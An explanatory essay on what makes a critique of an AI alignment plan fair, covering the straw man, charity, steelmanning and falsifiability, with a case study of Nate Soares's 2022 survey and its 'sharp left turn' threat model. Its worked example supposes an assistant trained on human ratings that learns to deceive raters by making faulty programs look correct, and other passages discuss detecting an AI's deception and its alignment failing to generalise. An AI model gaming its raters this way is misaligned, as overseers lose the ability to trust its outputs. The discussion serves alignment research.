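# How to judge whether a critique of an AI alignment plan is fair

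## What makes a critique of an alignment plan fair

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend, including in situations nobody foresaw when it was built. An alignment plan is a proposal for solving all or part of that problem. It may be a training method, such as rewarding a model when it answers honestly, or a research agenda, which sets out the questions a group means to work on and explains why the answers would help. It may also be a company's published strategy for keeping control of its systems as they become more capable. Plans vary widely in detail, since a training method can come with working code while a strategy may leave most of the technical choices for later.

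Suppose a developer plans to pay people to rate an AI assistant's answers, and to train the assistant to give the answers that they rate as true. The developer could try this on an existing model within weeks, but the trial would not settle whether the plan works in the harder case of a later model whose answers are too difficult for the raters to check. Many alignment plans similarly concern systems more capable than any that their authors can experiment on, and a failure on the real system might do too much damage to serve as a lesson for next time. People therefore judge such plans largely by argument, before a full trial is possible. They imagine somebody carrying out the plan and look for the point at which it fails.

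Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), who ran a $100,000 contest for criticism of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), gave a related reason for paying critics. They said that many of the movement's ideas were new and untested, and that charities, unlike companies, cannot use profit and loss to judge whether they are succeeding. A plan for a system that does not exist yet has no such measure either, so a mistaken plan or a mistaken objection can stand for years.

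### Five judging rules and three tests

AI-Plans.com, a website that collects alignment plans and criticisms of them, tried to write down what good criticism requires. The organisers announced five criteria for a ten-day contest that began on 1 August 2023 and had a $500 prize fund.

| Criterion | What a critique had to do |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Represent the plan correctly; misrepresentation counted as unfair criticism |
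| Precision | Identify a specific problem, in an argument exact enough for someone to assess or refute |
| Communication | Make its point clearly and concisely, with little specialist language |
| Evidence | Rest on logical reasoning and objective evidence, not on speculative opinion |
| Novelty | Raise an issue that others had not already covered |

Only accuracy is purely a matter of fairness, and it is the only criterion under which the organisers used the word "unfair". Communication and novelty concern usefulness, since a muddled or repetitive critique wastes the reader's time but does not wrong the plan's author. Novelty is a doubtful measure even of usefulness, because an old objection that nobody has answered is still as damaging as when it was first raised. Vaintrob and colleagues were more relaxed about novelty. They welcomed new arguments but did not always require them, and they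 asked critics to check whether a reply to their argument already existed.

Precision and evidence make a critique more useful to everybody and fairer to the planner. A planner cannot answer an objection that identifies no failure, and should not have to disprove one made without evidence.

That gives three tests. Accuracy means the critique describes the plan as its authors state it. Precision means the objection names a specific failure, so that someone could check or refute it. The evidence standard is how much support, and what kind, a claim needs before it should persuade a reader. The contest's wording helps least with the evidence standard, because nearly every objection to a plan for future systems is somewhat speculative and the organisers did not explain where reasoning ends and speculation begins. Philosophers and others had worked on all three problems long before anyone wrote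 an alignment plan.

### Accuracy and the straw man

A straw man is a distorted or weakened version of a position that a critic attacks in place of the real one. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, Talisse and Aikin (2006) argued that the textbook account covers only one of the fallacy's two forms. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) summarizes their distinction. In the representation form, a critic misstates the strength of an opponent's argument. In the selection form, the critic picks a relatively weak opponent and so misstates the strength of the opposition as a whole.

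In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey (2014) call this kind of selection the "weak man" and add a "hollow man". Their example of plain misrepresentation is a proposal to amend the American Philosophical Association's expensive and stressful job interviews, to which somebody replies that abandoning the interviews completely would be undesirable. In their weak man example, a defender of local food offers several independent reasons, and a critic refutes the one about fuel savings and declares the whole movement ludicrous. In the hollow man, the critic invents a silly view and attributes it to unnamed people, often with the words "some say".

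A critic can easily make a straw man, a weak man or a hollow man of the rating plan. Claiming that the plan assumes raters never make mistakes is a straw man, because it doesn't assume that. Suppose the plan's author had defended it on the grounds that raters catch most falsehoods and that rating is cheap. A critic who dismisses the plan after showing only that rating is expensive has attacked a weak man. "Some people think a thumbs-up button will solve alignment" is a hollow man. The weak man is probably the hardest to catch, because every quotation in the critique may be genuine.

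Aikin and Casey think these moves are sometimes acceptable. Refuting a bad argument that many people accept can be useful, as long as the critic does not pretend that it was the best one available. The moves are fallacious when the critic uses them to end the discussion early and make the opponent look unworthy of a hearing. A critic may therefore attack a minor part of a plan if the critique presents it as minor.

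Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man* that readers can detect a misrepresentation only if they know what the correct representation would be, so someone who knows a plan only through its critics cannot apply the accuracy test.

Critics can help reassure such readers by following four rules reprinted in The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014). The philosopher Daniel Dennett credited the rules to Anatol Rapoport, a social psychologist and game theorist. The critic should first restate the target's position so well that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic should then list points of agreement, especially any that are not widely shared, and say what they have learned from the target. Only after that may the critic object. Dennett recommended this partly because it makes an opponent readier to listen. In a dispute over a plan,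 listing the agreements also narrows the disagreement. Once a critic of the rating plan grants that raters will catch obvious falsehoods, both sides know that they are arguing about the subtle ones.

Writing on Econlib in 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter check called the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. A person passes by stating an opponent's view so well that people who hold it take the statement for one of their own. Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain what conservatives think, while conservatives cannot do the reverse. To test this, Caplan, a libertarian, suggested that he join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians.

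Concealing the writer's real views matters in an ideological Turing test. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) describes an early attempt, in which a libertarian blogger simulated liberal arguments and more readers judged the imitation a failure than a success. The blogger attributed this partly to readers being on their guard because they already knew the author's real opinions. Critics of alignment plans nearly always write under their own names, so they face the same handicap. Caplan also conceded that the test works less well for highly idiosyncratic views, and an alignment plan may have only one author and a handful of supporters. Showing the plan's author a draft summary is an easy but imperfect substitute, because an author who dislikes the objection can reject any summary that leads to it. Readers then have to compare the summary with the plan themselves.

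### The limit of charity

The principle of charity is the rule of choosing the most reasonable reading that a text allows. The philosopher Neil Wilson named it in the late 1950s, using the example of a speaker who says, among other things, that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and was married to Boadicea. To work out whom the speaker means by "Caesar", Wilson advised picking the individual who makes the largest number of the statements true. That individual is Julius Caesar, and the speaker is wrong about the marriage. Charity in this form helps a reader find out what somebody means without explaining away their errors.

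Writers on argument often ask critics to follow a principle of charity. In *Uncharitable Thoughts About Charity*, Govier quotes a version that Ralph Johnson took from Michael Scriven, under which a critic "should provide the best possible interpretation of the material under consideration". Govier objected that the principle hides significant ambiguities. The "best" interpretation might mean the one most faithful to the author or the one that makes the strongest argument, and these differ when a plan is flawed. In *A New Approach to Charity*, Govier reports that many authors still teach a strong principle, under which readers should make the premises as plausible and the inferences as supportive as they can. Govier defends a moderate principle instead.

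The strong principle is now popularly called steelmanning, which means answering a better version of an argument than the one its author gave. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Rob Bensinger (2022) argued that steelmanning is a poor general habit. Bensinger thinks that what somebody believes is a question of fact, and that replacing the belief with a more attractive one makes both the belief and its mistakes harder to see. Bensinger wants critics to try to pass the ideological Turing test by getting the substance of a view right, not the mannerisms. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who complained that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

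Zack Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, replied that people who want the truth usually care more about the world than about one another's opinions of it. If a critic's objection is faulty but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, Davis wants to repair it and learn from it, much as a programmer accepts a colleague's suggested change with corrections. He also opposes making critics pass a test before they speak, since that would make flaws harder to report. He concedes that some people make an argument worse when they try to improve it, and he would require the test for them.

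The two mostly answer different questions. In *A Dialogic Exercise*, Govier has a character called Charmides argue for generous repair. He examines arguments to find out whether their conclusions are true, and for that purpose any improvement is welcome. Someone asking whether human ratings could ever make an AI honest can likewise add expert panels or software that checks the raters' work. But someone asking whether the rating plan will work should not add them, because the repaired plan is a different plan, and a favourable verdict on it gives no reassurance if the developer goes ahead with the original.

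Repairing an argument can also be unfair to third parties. Aikin and Casey call a misplaced improvement an "iron man", and their example is a television interview in which Lesley Stahl of CBS asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor to reconcile his party's opposition to tax rises with Ronald Reagan's having raised taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan ever had. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's time in office. That claim was more defensible, but Cantor had not made it, and attributing it to him made Stahl look careless with facts she had right.

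Aikin and Casey give four signs of excessive charity: the improved argument makes earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man, it is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed, improving the argument would take more time than people have while clearer issues wait, and a reply would encourage more badly formed arguments. Lewiński makes a more general version of the first point in *The Paradox of Charity*. An analyst who is charitable to one side of a dispute easily becomes uncharitable to the other, and Lewiński would limit the principle of charity according to context.

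Alignment plans leave much unstated, so a supporter can answer a critique by adding to the plan. If a supporter of the rating plan says that raters would obviously have software to help them, a critic who took the plan as written appears to have misunderstood it. The honest course is to judge the plan separately as written and with the addition, and to say who proposed the addition.

### Precision and refutation

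The demand for precision comes mostly from the philosopher Karl Popper. In the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalled how in 1919 he compared Einstein's theory of gravitation with the psychologies of Freud and Adler. Einstein's theory implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so stars near the sun should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Photographs showing no shift would have refuted the theory. The psychological theories could not be refuted in this way. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared commit a crime and the second that he dared attempt a rescue. For Popper, a good theory forbids certain things from happening, and a theory that no conceivable event could refute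 is not scientific.

"The AI will find a way around it" is an Adlerian objection. If the assistant misbehaves, the critic was right, and if it behaves well, the critic can say that it hasn't found a way around the plan yet or is hiding it. A precise objection rules out some outcomes. The best way to make one is often to give a counterexample, a concrete situation in which people follow the plan correctly and it still fails. For example, a critic of the rating plan might describe a long computer program with a fault that no rater will notice. The planner can then respond, perhaps by showing that the situation cannot arise or that the plan already deals with it.

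Popper meant refutation by observation, but criticism of plans needs a somewhat wider idea of refutation. A critic may object that one step of a plan does not follow from the step before, and a planner can refute that by pointing to a premise the critic overlooked. AI-Plans.com asked for an argument that someone could assess or refute, which allows both kinds of refutation. It is harder to decide how much weight to give an argument that no available experiment could refute, and reviewers of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disagreed about this.

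Even where an experiment is possible, the result may not settle the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains why, using an argument that goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem and that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended to all knowledge. A hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, such as assumptions about the instruments or about what else is present. When a prediction fails, either the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false, but the failure does not show which. When astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. Others tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan,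 but this failed, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the anomaly.

Both sides of an argument about a plan can use this escape. If a developer tries the rating plan and the assistant becomes no more honest, the planner can blame careless raters. If it does become more honest, a critic who predicted otherwise can reply that the model was too weak to fool anyone. Either excuse might be true, as the one about Uranus was. Popper accepted that a theory can always be rescued this way, but held that an ad hoc rescue lowers its scientific standing. The planner and critic can guard against this by writing down their side assumptions before the trial, such as how skilled the raters must be and how capable the model. An excuse that appears on neither list should then carry less weight.

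### What kind of support, and how much

In his lecture, Popper also recalls describing to Adler a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler had not seen the child, but he explained the case at once and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper answered that the experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. Cases do not support a theory that would have explained them whatever they looked like, and Popper counted a confirmation only when the prediction had been risky. A critic who backs an objection with a long list of AI mishaps should likewise expect to be asked what the record would look like if the objection were false.

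How much support a critic owes depends on the claim. Two sentences about the rating plan can sound alike and carry quite different burdens of proof, that is, different duties to supply support:

- "The author has not shown that raters can check difficult answers." This needs only an accurate reading of the plan. Since the author proposes to rely on the raters, it falls to the author to show that they are up to it.
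- "Raters will fail to check difficult answers, and the assistant will learn to deceive them." This is a forecast, and the burden of supporting it lies with the critic.

It is easy to argue that a plan has a gap and then conclude that the plan will fail. Reasoning alone can establish that the gap exists, but someone has to count raters' mistakes to establish how often they happen.

Evidence is also more useful when it addresses a crux, a claim that would change someone's mind about the topic if it were settled. Bensinger suggests organising arguments around cruxes. If the planner would drop the rating plan on learning that raters miss half of all hidden faults, a small study of how many faults raters miss would help more than a lot of general argument about whether AI systems deceive.

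### Fair and correct

A critique can pass all three tests and still be wrong. Vaintrob and colleagues asked entrants for "epistemic legibility", which they explained as being easy to argue with, which is different from being correct. A fair critic risks more embarrassment than an unfair one, because a precise claim is easier to disprove.

An unfair critique can also reach a true conclusion. Popper was not asking when a theory is true, and he remarked that pseudo-science may stumble on the truth. He thought that much of what Freud and Adler said was important, even though their theories were untestable as they stood. So a reader who rejects a warning about the rating plan because it is vague still doesn't know whether the plan is safe.

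Caplan argued that a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. By that reasoning, an objection from someone who clearly understands the plan deserves more attention than one from someone who does not, other things being equal. The critic's understanding is modest evidence that the objection is right, and a direct check of the objection should override it.

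A critique's usefulness is independent of its fairness and correctness. A fair and correct critique may be of little use if it concerns a detail that the planner could change in an afternoon. A mistaken critique can still be valuable when the reply to it reveals an unstated assumption. Vaintrob and colleagues were willing to give prizes to entrants who checked a piece of work and found it sound.

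### One objection, written twice

Suppose a critic responds to the rating plan like this:

> This plan assumes that human raters are never wrong. AI systems always end up manipulating the people who judge them, so the approach is naive and will end badly.

The opening sentence fails on accuracy, since the plan depends on raters being good enough and not on their being perfect. "Will end badly" fails on precision, because it describes no event that anyone could look for. "Always" is a claim about every AI system, and the critic offers no support for it. There is a reasonable worry in there all the same, and the critic could have put it this way (the figures are as imaginary as the plan):

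> The plan is to train an assistant to give answers that paid raters mark as true. This should discourage falsehoods that the raters can recognise, but it may not work for answers they cannot check. When a rater marks a faulty program as correct, the assistant earns the same reward as for a working one. In a pilot study, raters with ten minutes per program accepted 18 of 40 faulty programs. Training will probably raise that share, because it rewards whatever makes a faulty program look right, but the pilot did not test this. A developer could test it by training an assistant as the plan describes, then showing the raters 40 faulty programs it wrote before training and 40 it wrote after. If they accept no more of the later programs, the prediction is wrong. This critique assumes that the raters cannot run the programs, which the plan does not specify.

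In this version, the critic describes the plan as written and concedes what it does well. The critic gives a counterexample and names a result they would accept as evidence against their prediction. The pilot supports the claim that raters make mistakes, and the critic doesn't use it as evidence of what training will do. The critic also states the assumption about running programs, so the planner can dispute it.

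The planner might well reply that raters will run every program against a set of tests. That would answer much of the objection, although the objection was fair to the plan as it stood. Or the developer might run the experiment and find that raters accept 12 of the later programs. The critic's prediction would then be wrong, but still fair. If raters accept 27, the angry version of the critique would also have pointed to a real problem, but nobody could have used it to work out which answers to check.

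## Nate Soares's 2022 survey of plans: criticism by paraphrase

In July 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, published a survey of about a dozen alignment plans. He wanted to explain why he thought the field was neglecting its hardest problem. For most of the plans he wrote a short dialogue in which an "imaginary" version of a researcher proposes the plan and a character named Nate replies. Rob Bensinger, who argued in the same year that critics should try to pass the ideological Turing test, helped write and edit the survey.

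Soares makes much the same objection to nearly every plan. His descriptions of the plans are short because he was checking only whether each one answered that objection.

### The sharp left turn

The objection concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system competent across most fields, including ones far from its training. Soares expects that at some point a system's abilities will quite suddenly start to work in such fields, and that it will then be able to reshape the world as humans, unlike chimpanzees, have done. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He also expects that whatever made the system behave well until then will not carry over. The AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry includes both parts in its definition.

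Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and it gave them instincts, such as hunger, that helped them do so. Humans later became clever enough to invent birth control. Much of what people can do today is stored in their culture and textbooks, where natural selection has little effect on it.

Soares thinks AI training could go the same way. Developers train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the model's internal numbers so that it scores better. As long as all of the model's abilities come from this procedure, each change can make it a little more capable and a little better behaved. But the model might begin to gain abilities through its own reasoning and discoveries. Soares expects those gains to build on one another without making the model any better aligned.

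Soares illustrates the difficulty with a system meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, and developers could train the system to make diamond-like things in many test environments. Soares predicts that after the turn it would still "wander off and do some other thing", and he says nobody has much idea how to prevent this. He expects it to be even harder to build a system that reliably tells the truth, because truth is much harder to define than diamond.

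This objection is more precise than "the AI will find a way around it" because Soares names an event and says what will go wrong when it happens. A system that went through the event and stayed aligned would refute him, but that test would come very late. Some people had told him that they would reconsider if language models turned out to be strangely bad at ethical questions. He replied that his view did not imply that they would be, and that he did not expect much more warning than people already had. The behaviour of today's models, good or bad, should therefore count for little in judging his view.

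Soares also offered little support for the objection. He sets out the idea in a companion post, *A central AI alignment problem*, where he says he is summarizing his point instead of arguing for it. He was "not terribly happy" with the text and published it as better than nothing. In the survey, he says he is not trying to give full arguments for his verdicts either. Readers can still use those verdicts as conditional claims that, if a sharp left turn is coming, the plan has no answer to it. Readers who doubt the turn is coming learn much less from them.

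### The imaginary authors

Soares drew on quite different material for different researchers, and he often says so in the heading of a dialogue.

| Researcher and plan | Basis of the portrait | Soares's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt: train AI systems to be truthful | Soares's summary, labelled "possibly-mischaracterized"; the two had argued in person | Assumes that the hard problem is solved |
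| Ryan Greenblatt: eliciting latent knowledge | Greenblatt stands in for Paul Christiano, who had been on vacation | Assumes that most new abilities come from gradient descent |
| Eric Drexler: divide AI into narrow services | Soares's summary | Goes around the problem |
| Evan Hubinger: find a training method that produces capable and aligned systems together, then release it | A recent private conversation | Adds two steps to an assumed solution |
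| Vivek Hebbar: train hard on a correct measure of what people value | A conversation, "summarized (perhaps poorly)" | Assumes that all abilities come from training |
| Richard Ngo or Rohin Shah: no specific plan | "A fairly straw version" of someone with similar intuitions | Does not engage with the problem |
| John Wentworth: find concepts that humans and AI systems share | Soares's summary | Attacks the problem, but probably won't work |
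| Neel Nanda: learn to read the inner workings of AI systems | Soares's summary | Worth doing, but solves the problem only if it succeeds wildly |
| Stuart Armstrong: extend concepts learned in training to new situations | Real quotations | Might help a little if other work solves the problem |

Some of the dialogues contain good arguments, including the one on eliciting latent knowledge. This is a proposal to train a second system that reports what the first one knows, including whether it is considering deception. Soares argues that if the second system does not keep up with the first through the sharp left turn, it will stop understanding the first system's concepts. If it does keep up, it has gone through a sharp left turn of its own, and supporters of the proposal have to explain why its reports are still honest. They can answer this argument without first disputing how Soares described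 the proposal.

The dialogue with "Imaginary Richard/Rohin" is weaker. The character starts well, by accusing Soares of overconfidence and pointing out that natural selection never tried to make humans care about spreading their genes. If nobody was trying, the failure is weak evidence about what a careful developer could achieve. Soares then asks for specific ideas, and the character replies, "Train it, while being aware of inner alignment issues, and hope for the best." (Inner alignment is the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal it was trained on.) Soares wrote both parts, so he decided when the character ran out of arguments. In a real conversation, Ngo or Shah might have conceded as much, or might have named five techniques and asked which of them fails.

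One real person, Bensinger, interrupts the draft to ask why Wentworth's proposal counts as an attack on the central problem when one of Drexler's does not. Soares answers that Drexler hopes humans with narrow AI systems can make the world safe before anyone builds a system that takes the turn, whereas Wentworth wants to understand the concepts of a system that has already taken it. Soares wrote this passage, one of the clearest in the survey, because a real reader was puzzled.

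At the end of the survey, Soares counted about three MIRI-supported approaches that attack part of the hard problem, one or two others that might help if they succeed wildly, and about two that could add a little safety. He put "9+ approaches" in a last group, which either assume the problem away or try to avoid facing it. These are very different criticisms, because assuming a problem away is a mistake but avoiding it could be sensible. Soares knew this and said it was nice to have some people trying to avoid it, although he did not expect any attempt he had seen to work.

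### The warnings and the section with real quotations

Soares acknowledged the weaknesses of his method. Before the first dialogue he says that he is "probably misunderstanding the various proposals in important ways", or reducing them to stupider versions, and he apologizes to anyone he has misrepresented. He also commends everyone whose plan he discusses. In a footnote he says he showed "a few of the dialogs" to the people concerned, but skipped this step for most of the dialogues because it had delayed publication and he had other posts waiting.

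Armstrong's section was an exception. Soares could not work out Armstrong's views from the published writing, so he sent a draft to Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman. They asked him to use their words instead of his paraphrases, and he did. He says that with more time he would have shown every dialogue to its subject and revised it until he could pass each person's ideological Turing test. But the delay over this section persuaded him that doing so would not be worth the time, and he hoped that readers' comments would correct his mistakes.

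Because Soares quoted Armstrong and Gorman, he could not write Armstrong's concessions for him, and readers could see which words were theirs. In the other dialogues, a reader who finds a silly sentence can't tell whether it comes from the plan or from the paraphrase. Quoting didn't stop Soares from giving Armstrong's plan a mostly negative verdict. It doesn't guarantee fairness either, since Soares still wrote the replies and even genuine quotations can make a weak man.

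### What the people in the survey said

Soares also posted the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Cotton-Barratt thanked him for raising the subject and then corrected the way he had been portrayed. Soares's imaginary Owen proposes to make AGIs truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Cotton-Barratt replied that *Truthful AI*, a paper he had written with others, was not an attempt to solve the hard part of alignment. He hoped that work on truthfulness would leave society better placed to handle hard problems and attract talented people who might learn something useful for alignment. The idea of questioning a fully truthful AI did come up in that work, but he called it "more a hypothetical sideshow than a real plan".

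Cotton-Barratt told Soares, "I don't want to accept the charge of missing the point," but he accepted the charge that he had chosen not to work on the hard part. He said he could not yet see that part clearly, and that work begun too early might miss it completely. He preferred to build up knowledge around it and check back from time to time. He said he was explaining this so that Soares would know what an argument would have to change to persuade him.

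Cotton-Barratt's reply barely weakens the survey's main conclusion. Soares wanted to show that few people were working on the hard problem, and Cotton-Barratt agreed that he was not working on it. But Soares had also written that "he's just failing to engage with this hard problem", which was wrong, or at least badly incomplete, because Cotton-Barratt had thought about the problem and decided to approach it indirectly. Soares had mistaken a side idea for Cotton-Barratt's plan, though he was right that it was weak as a plan.

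Christiano's reply was mostly about precision. He went through the ways a system might gain new capabilities, argued that none of them breaks his approach, and complained that the objection was too vague to help. A researcher who hears only that a turn is coming doesn't know which part of a method to change. But Soares had been fairly specific about one way new abilities might arise, in his comparison with human culture. The two could have made progress on that case by describing a particular system, saying how it acquires an ability outside gradient descent, and asking whether further training could still correct what it does with the ability. Without such a case, Christiano can defend his method against every route he thinks of, and Soares can still say he missed the dangerous one.

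Other readers paraphrased Soares in turn. He had compared AI before and after the turn to apes and humans, and one reader asked whether he meant that studying animal brains is useless for understanding human ones. Another commenter thought that was too strong and attributed a milder view to "My Nate-model", in which researchers would have too little time to understand the new kind of mind once they had built it. A further complaint was about work that Soares had left out. A commenter who had designed an agent with a mathematical guarantee, under some strong assumptions, that it would not try to kill everyone was baffled that neither Soares nor anyone else in the effective altruism community discussed it.

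### The sharp left turn after the survey

Several researchers later made the idea more precise. Victoria Krakovna and three colleagues published *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model*, whose first part covers the claims and mechanisms. Soares had imagined Nanda asking only "What if we get a lot of interpretability?" Nanda wrote a post with Ethan Perez called *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming*. That title contradicts one of Soares's more important claims, that there will be little advance evidence. Researchers can investigate that claim before any turn takes place.

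In January 2025, Steven Byrnes reviewed the whole debate in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He replaces the evolution analogy with an improved one and finds reasons in it for both reassurance and concern. He also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. He thinks the two sides disagree partly because one imagines an AI that works things out largely on its own, while the other imagines an AI that people keep supervising. He ends up mostly pessimistic, though he suggests some approaches that might work.

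If Byrnes is right about the two pictures, then the disagreement depends partly on the amount of supervision, which the 2022 dialogues leave out. Hebbar's character comes closest to raising it. He says that every training step gives the system some information about what people value, and Nate replies that many of the system's gains will come from elsewhere. They are describing different ways of developing an AI. Soares has not become less worried, and in 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the wider case for alarm to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

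### A critique that restated the agenda first

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a critique of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions that took a very different approach from Soares's. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most of the detail, such as the speed at which a gear turns, which leaves out the motion of each atom. Wentworth hypothesizes that many different minds, including humans and AI systems, will settle on much the same abstractions. If so, people may be able to find human concepts inside an AI system and direct the system towards them.

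The three critics spent most of a very long post explaining Wentworth's hypothesis before they objected to any of it. They divided it into two main claims and nine smaller ones, some of which he had not stated separately, and told readers which sections described his views and which gave their own. They also met him to confirm that they had understood, and showed him a draft.

They restated his mathematics as well, and wrote out full proofs where he had published only sketches. One result, the telephone theorem, is about information that passes through a long series of steps, like a message whispered along a line of people. Call the original message X₀ and what the person at step *t* hears Xₜ. The mutual information I(X₀; Xₜ) measures how much Xₜ reveals about X₀. Each person hears only the one before, so this quantity can never rise along the line:

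I(X₀; X₁) ≥ I(X₀; X₂) ≥ I(X₀; X₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

A quantity that never rises and cannot fall below zero must level off. The information left after that point passes from step to step almost perfectly, and the best summary of it approaches a limit. Wentworth proposed that natural abstractions are information that lasts in this way. He later described them as functions of redundant information, which can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. The speed of a gear is an example, because you can measure it from any small patch of the gear.

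The objections that followed were specific enough to check:

- **Choice of variables.** Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of a point or both to the right of it. Each particle's position then reveals something about the other's, so the system contains redundant information. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and in that description the redundancy disappears. The definition therefore gives different answers for the same system.
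- **Infinite limits.** The telephone theorem describes what survives after infinitely many steps. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away and is lost in noise in another galaxy, so the abstractions that people use may not survive to the limit at all.
- **Encoding.** Two minds could hold the same information in such different forms that neither could make use of the other's. The theorems measure only how much information there is.

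The critics also noted that almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, there had been no major experiments. They disputed his statement that the core theory was "80% nailed down".

Wentworth said "Totally agree" to the objections about encoding and infinite limits, and was already working on both. He rejected the objection about variables, arguing that physical influences are local and that this strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. The critics were not convinced, since physicists use centres of mass all the time. He was only partly apologetic about rigour. He thought that academic habits reward work that is easy to defend over work that finds the truth quickly, and that formalizing ideas before having the right ones was a waste. When the critics said that he still seemed to think most of the theoretical work was finished, he answered, "Perhaps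 your instincts here are better than mine!" The finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

Soares's 2022 treatment of the same agenda was friendly and very short. In his imagined dialogue, Wentworth explains the idea in a few sentences, and Soares cheers because it is aimed at the right problem. Soares has doubts, which he plans to write up another time. The imaginary Wentworth then admits that he is mostly working on something else, and Soares replies with a sad face. The real Wentworth would have nothing to correct except perhaps the account of how he spends his time. Soares doesn't mention that the agenda includes theorems, or that they might not support the claims built on them.

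Soares wrote up his doubts in 2023, shortly after the three critics had published. He had questioned Wentworth throughout a journey of about 36 hours, and the two had also argued online. He found independently that one of Wentworth's theorems needed infinitely many variables, and objected that it therefore did not apply to ordinary things like windows, since "There are only finitely many windows!" He also wrote up an earlier argument with Wentworth, about whether markets are a good model of intelligence, as a stylized dialogue. This time he asked Wentworth to comment, and Wentworth said he did not think his views were "importantly misrepresented" at any point. Soares could write a fair dialogue when he had talked to the person at length and shown them the result, so the dialogue form was not what went wrong in 2022.

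He thought the three critics' post was better than his own, and on the mathematics it clearly was. It was also thorough, but one of the critics later regretted that they had not done more to convey their overall impression, which was far less optimistic than Wentworth's. Given another chance, this critic would focus more on a few key points and less on covering everything. Interest in the agenda had fallen by then, so fewer people needed the correction. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people still work on it. Its list of results includes a paper by Wentworth and David Lorell on concepts that stay stable between different ways of describing the world, and another that Lang co-wrote.

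### Does a disclaimer repair a misdescription?

Soares said he checked so few of his paraphrases because checking takes too long. His review of Wentworth is decent evidence for this. He had hoped to work through the technical details properly, but the draft sat unfinished for about a year until he gave up and published what he called a "half-assed" version. A dozen reviews on that scale might never have appeared. He also believed that the field was neglecting a problem that could kill everyone, and on that view a rough survey in July was worth more than a polished one the following year.

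But Soares was comparing full approval of every dialogue with almost no checking, and other checks would have taken less work than full approval. He could have sent Cotton-Barratt only the imaginary Owen's lines, about 80 words, without Nate's reply, asked whether they described his plan, and published after a week whatever happened. Cotton-Barratt could probably have said in a few minutes that they did not. This check would not have settled whether the plan was any good, but Soares would not have needed Cotton-Barratt's agreement on that. Soares could also have quoted a sentence or two from each published plan without asking permission.

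Checking with an author can also reveal things that a critic might not find alone. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that a proof he had mentioned in public was wrong. The proof concerned a claim that natural abstractions lead to an especially simple family of probability distributions, and he now thought there was an 80% chance that the claim itself was false. Critics who relied on his posts would have attacked, or even built on, a result he had given up.

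Comments are a poor substitute, although they worked for Cotton-Barratt. The misdescribed person has to notice the post and have time to reply, and readers have to reach the reply. On the Effective Altruism Forum, much of the discussion was about Soares's use of the word "dignity", and the correction sits below a long post that still describes Cotton-Barratt as failing to engage. Soares could have fixed this by adding one sentence next to the dialogue.

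The disclaimers make Soares more honest, and it would be unfair to accuse him of trying to deceive, since he never claimed to report the plans exactly. They help readers much less, because readers warned only that some portraits are probably wrong can't tell which ones, and can only trust all of them a little less. People also tend to remember the vivid line and forget the caveat. The labels on individual dialogues are more useful. Readers who see that a dialogue was "summarized (perhaps poorly)" from a conversation know there may be no text to check, and those who see "a fairly straw version" know not to treat the speech as Ngo's or Shah's view.

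A disclaimer about details is enough when the conclusion does not depend on them. Soares's claim that few researchers were working on the sharp left turn could hold even if he had described several plans badly, and it did hold after Cotton-Barratt's correction. But his verdicts on named people's plans depend on his having described each plan accurately. Judged on accuracy, the survey is therefore a reasonable guide to Soares's worries but an unreliable guide to what the other researchers were proposing.

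Wentworth later took part in a real dialogue of this kind. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, someone assessing his grant application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on AI risk, questions him about his research. The assessor opens with a joking paraphrase of the application that ends "can you give me money?" This paraphrase is about as loose as anything in Soares's survey, but Wentworth was there and could reply to it directly.

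## Guaranteed Safe AI: a dispute over what the plan claims

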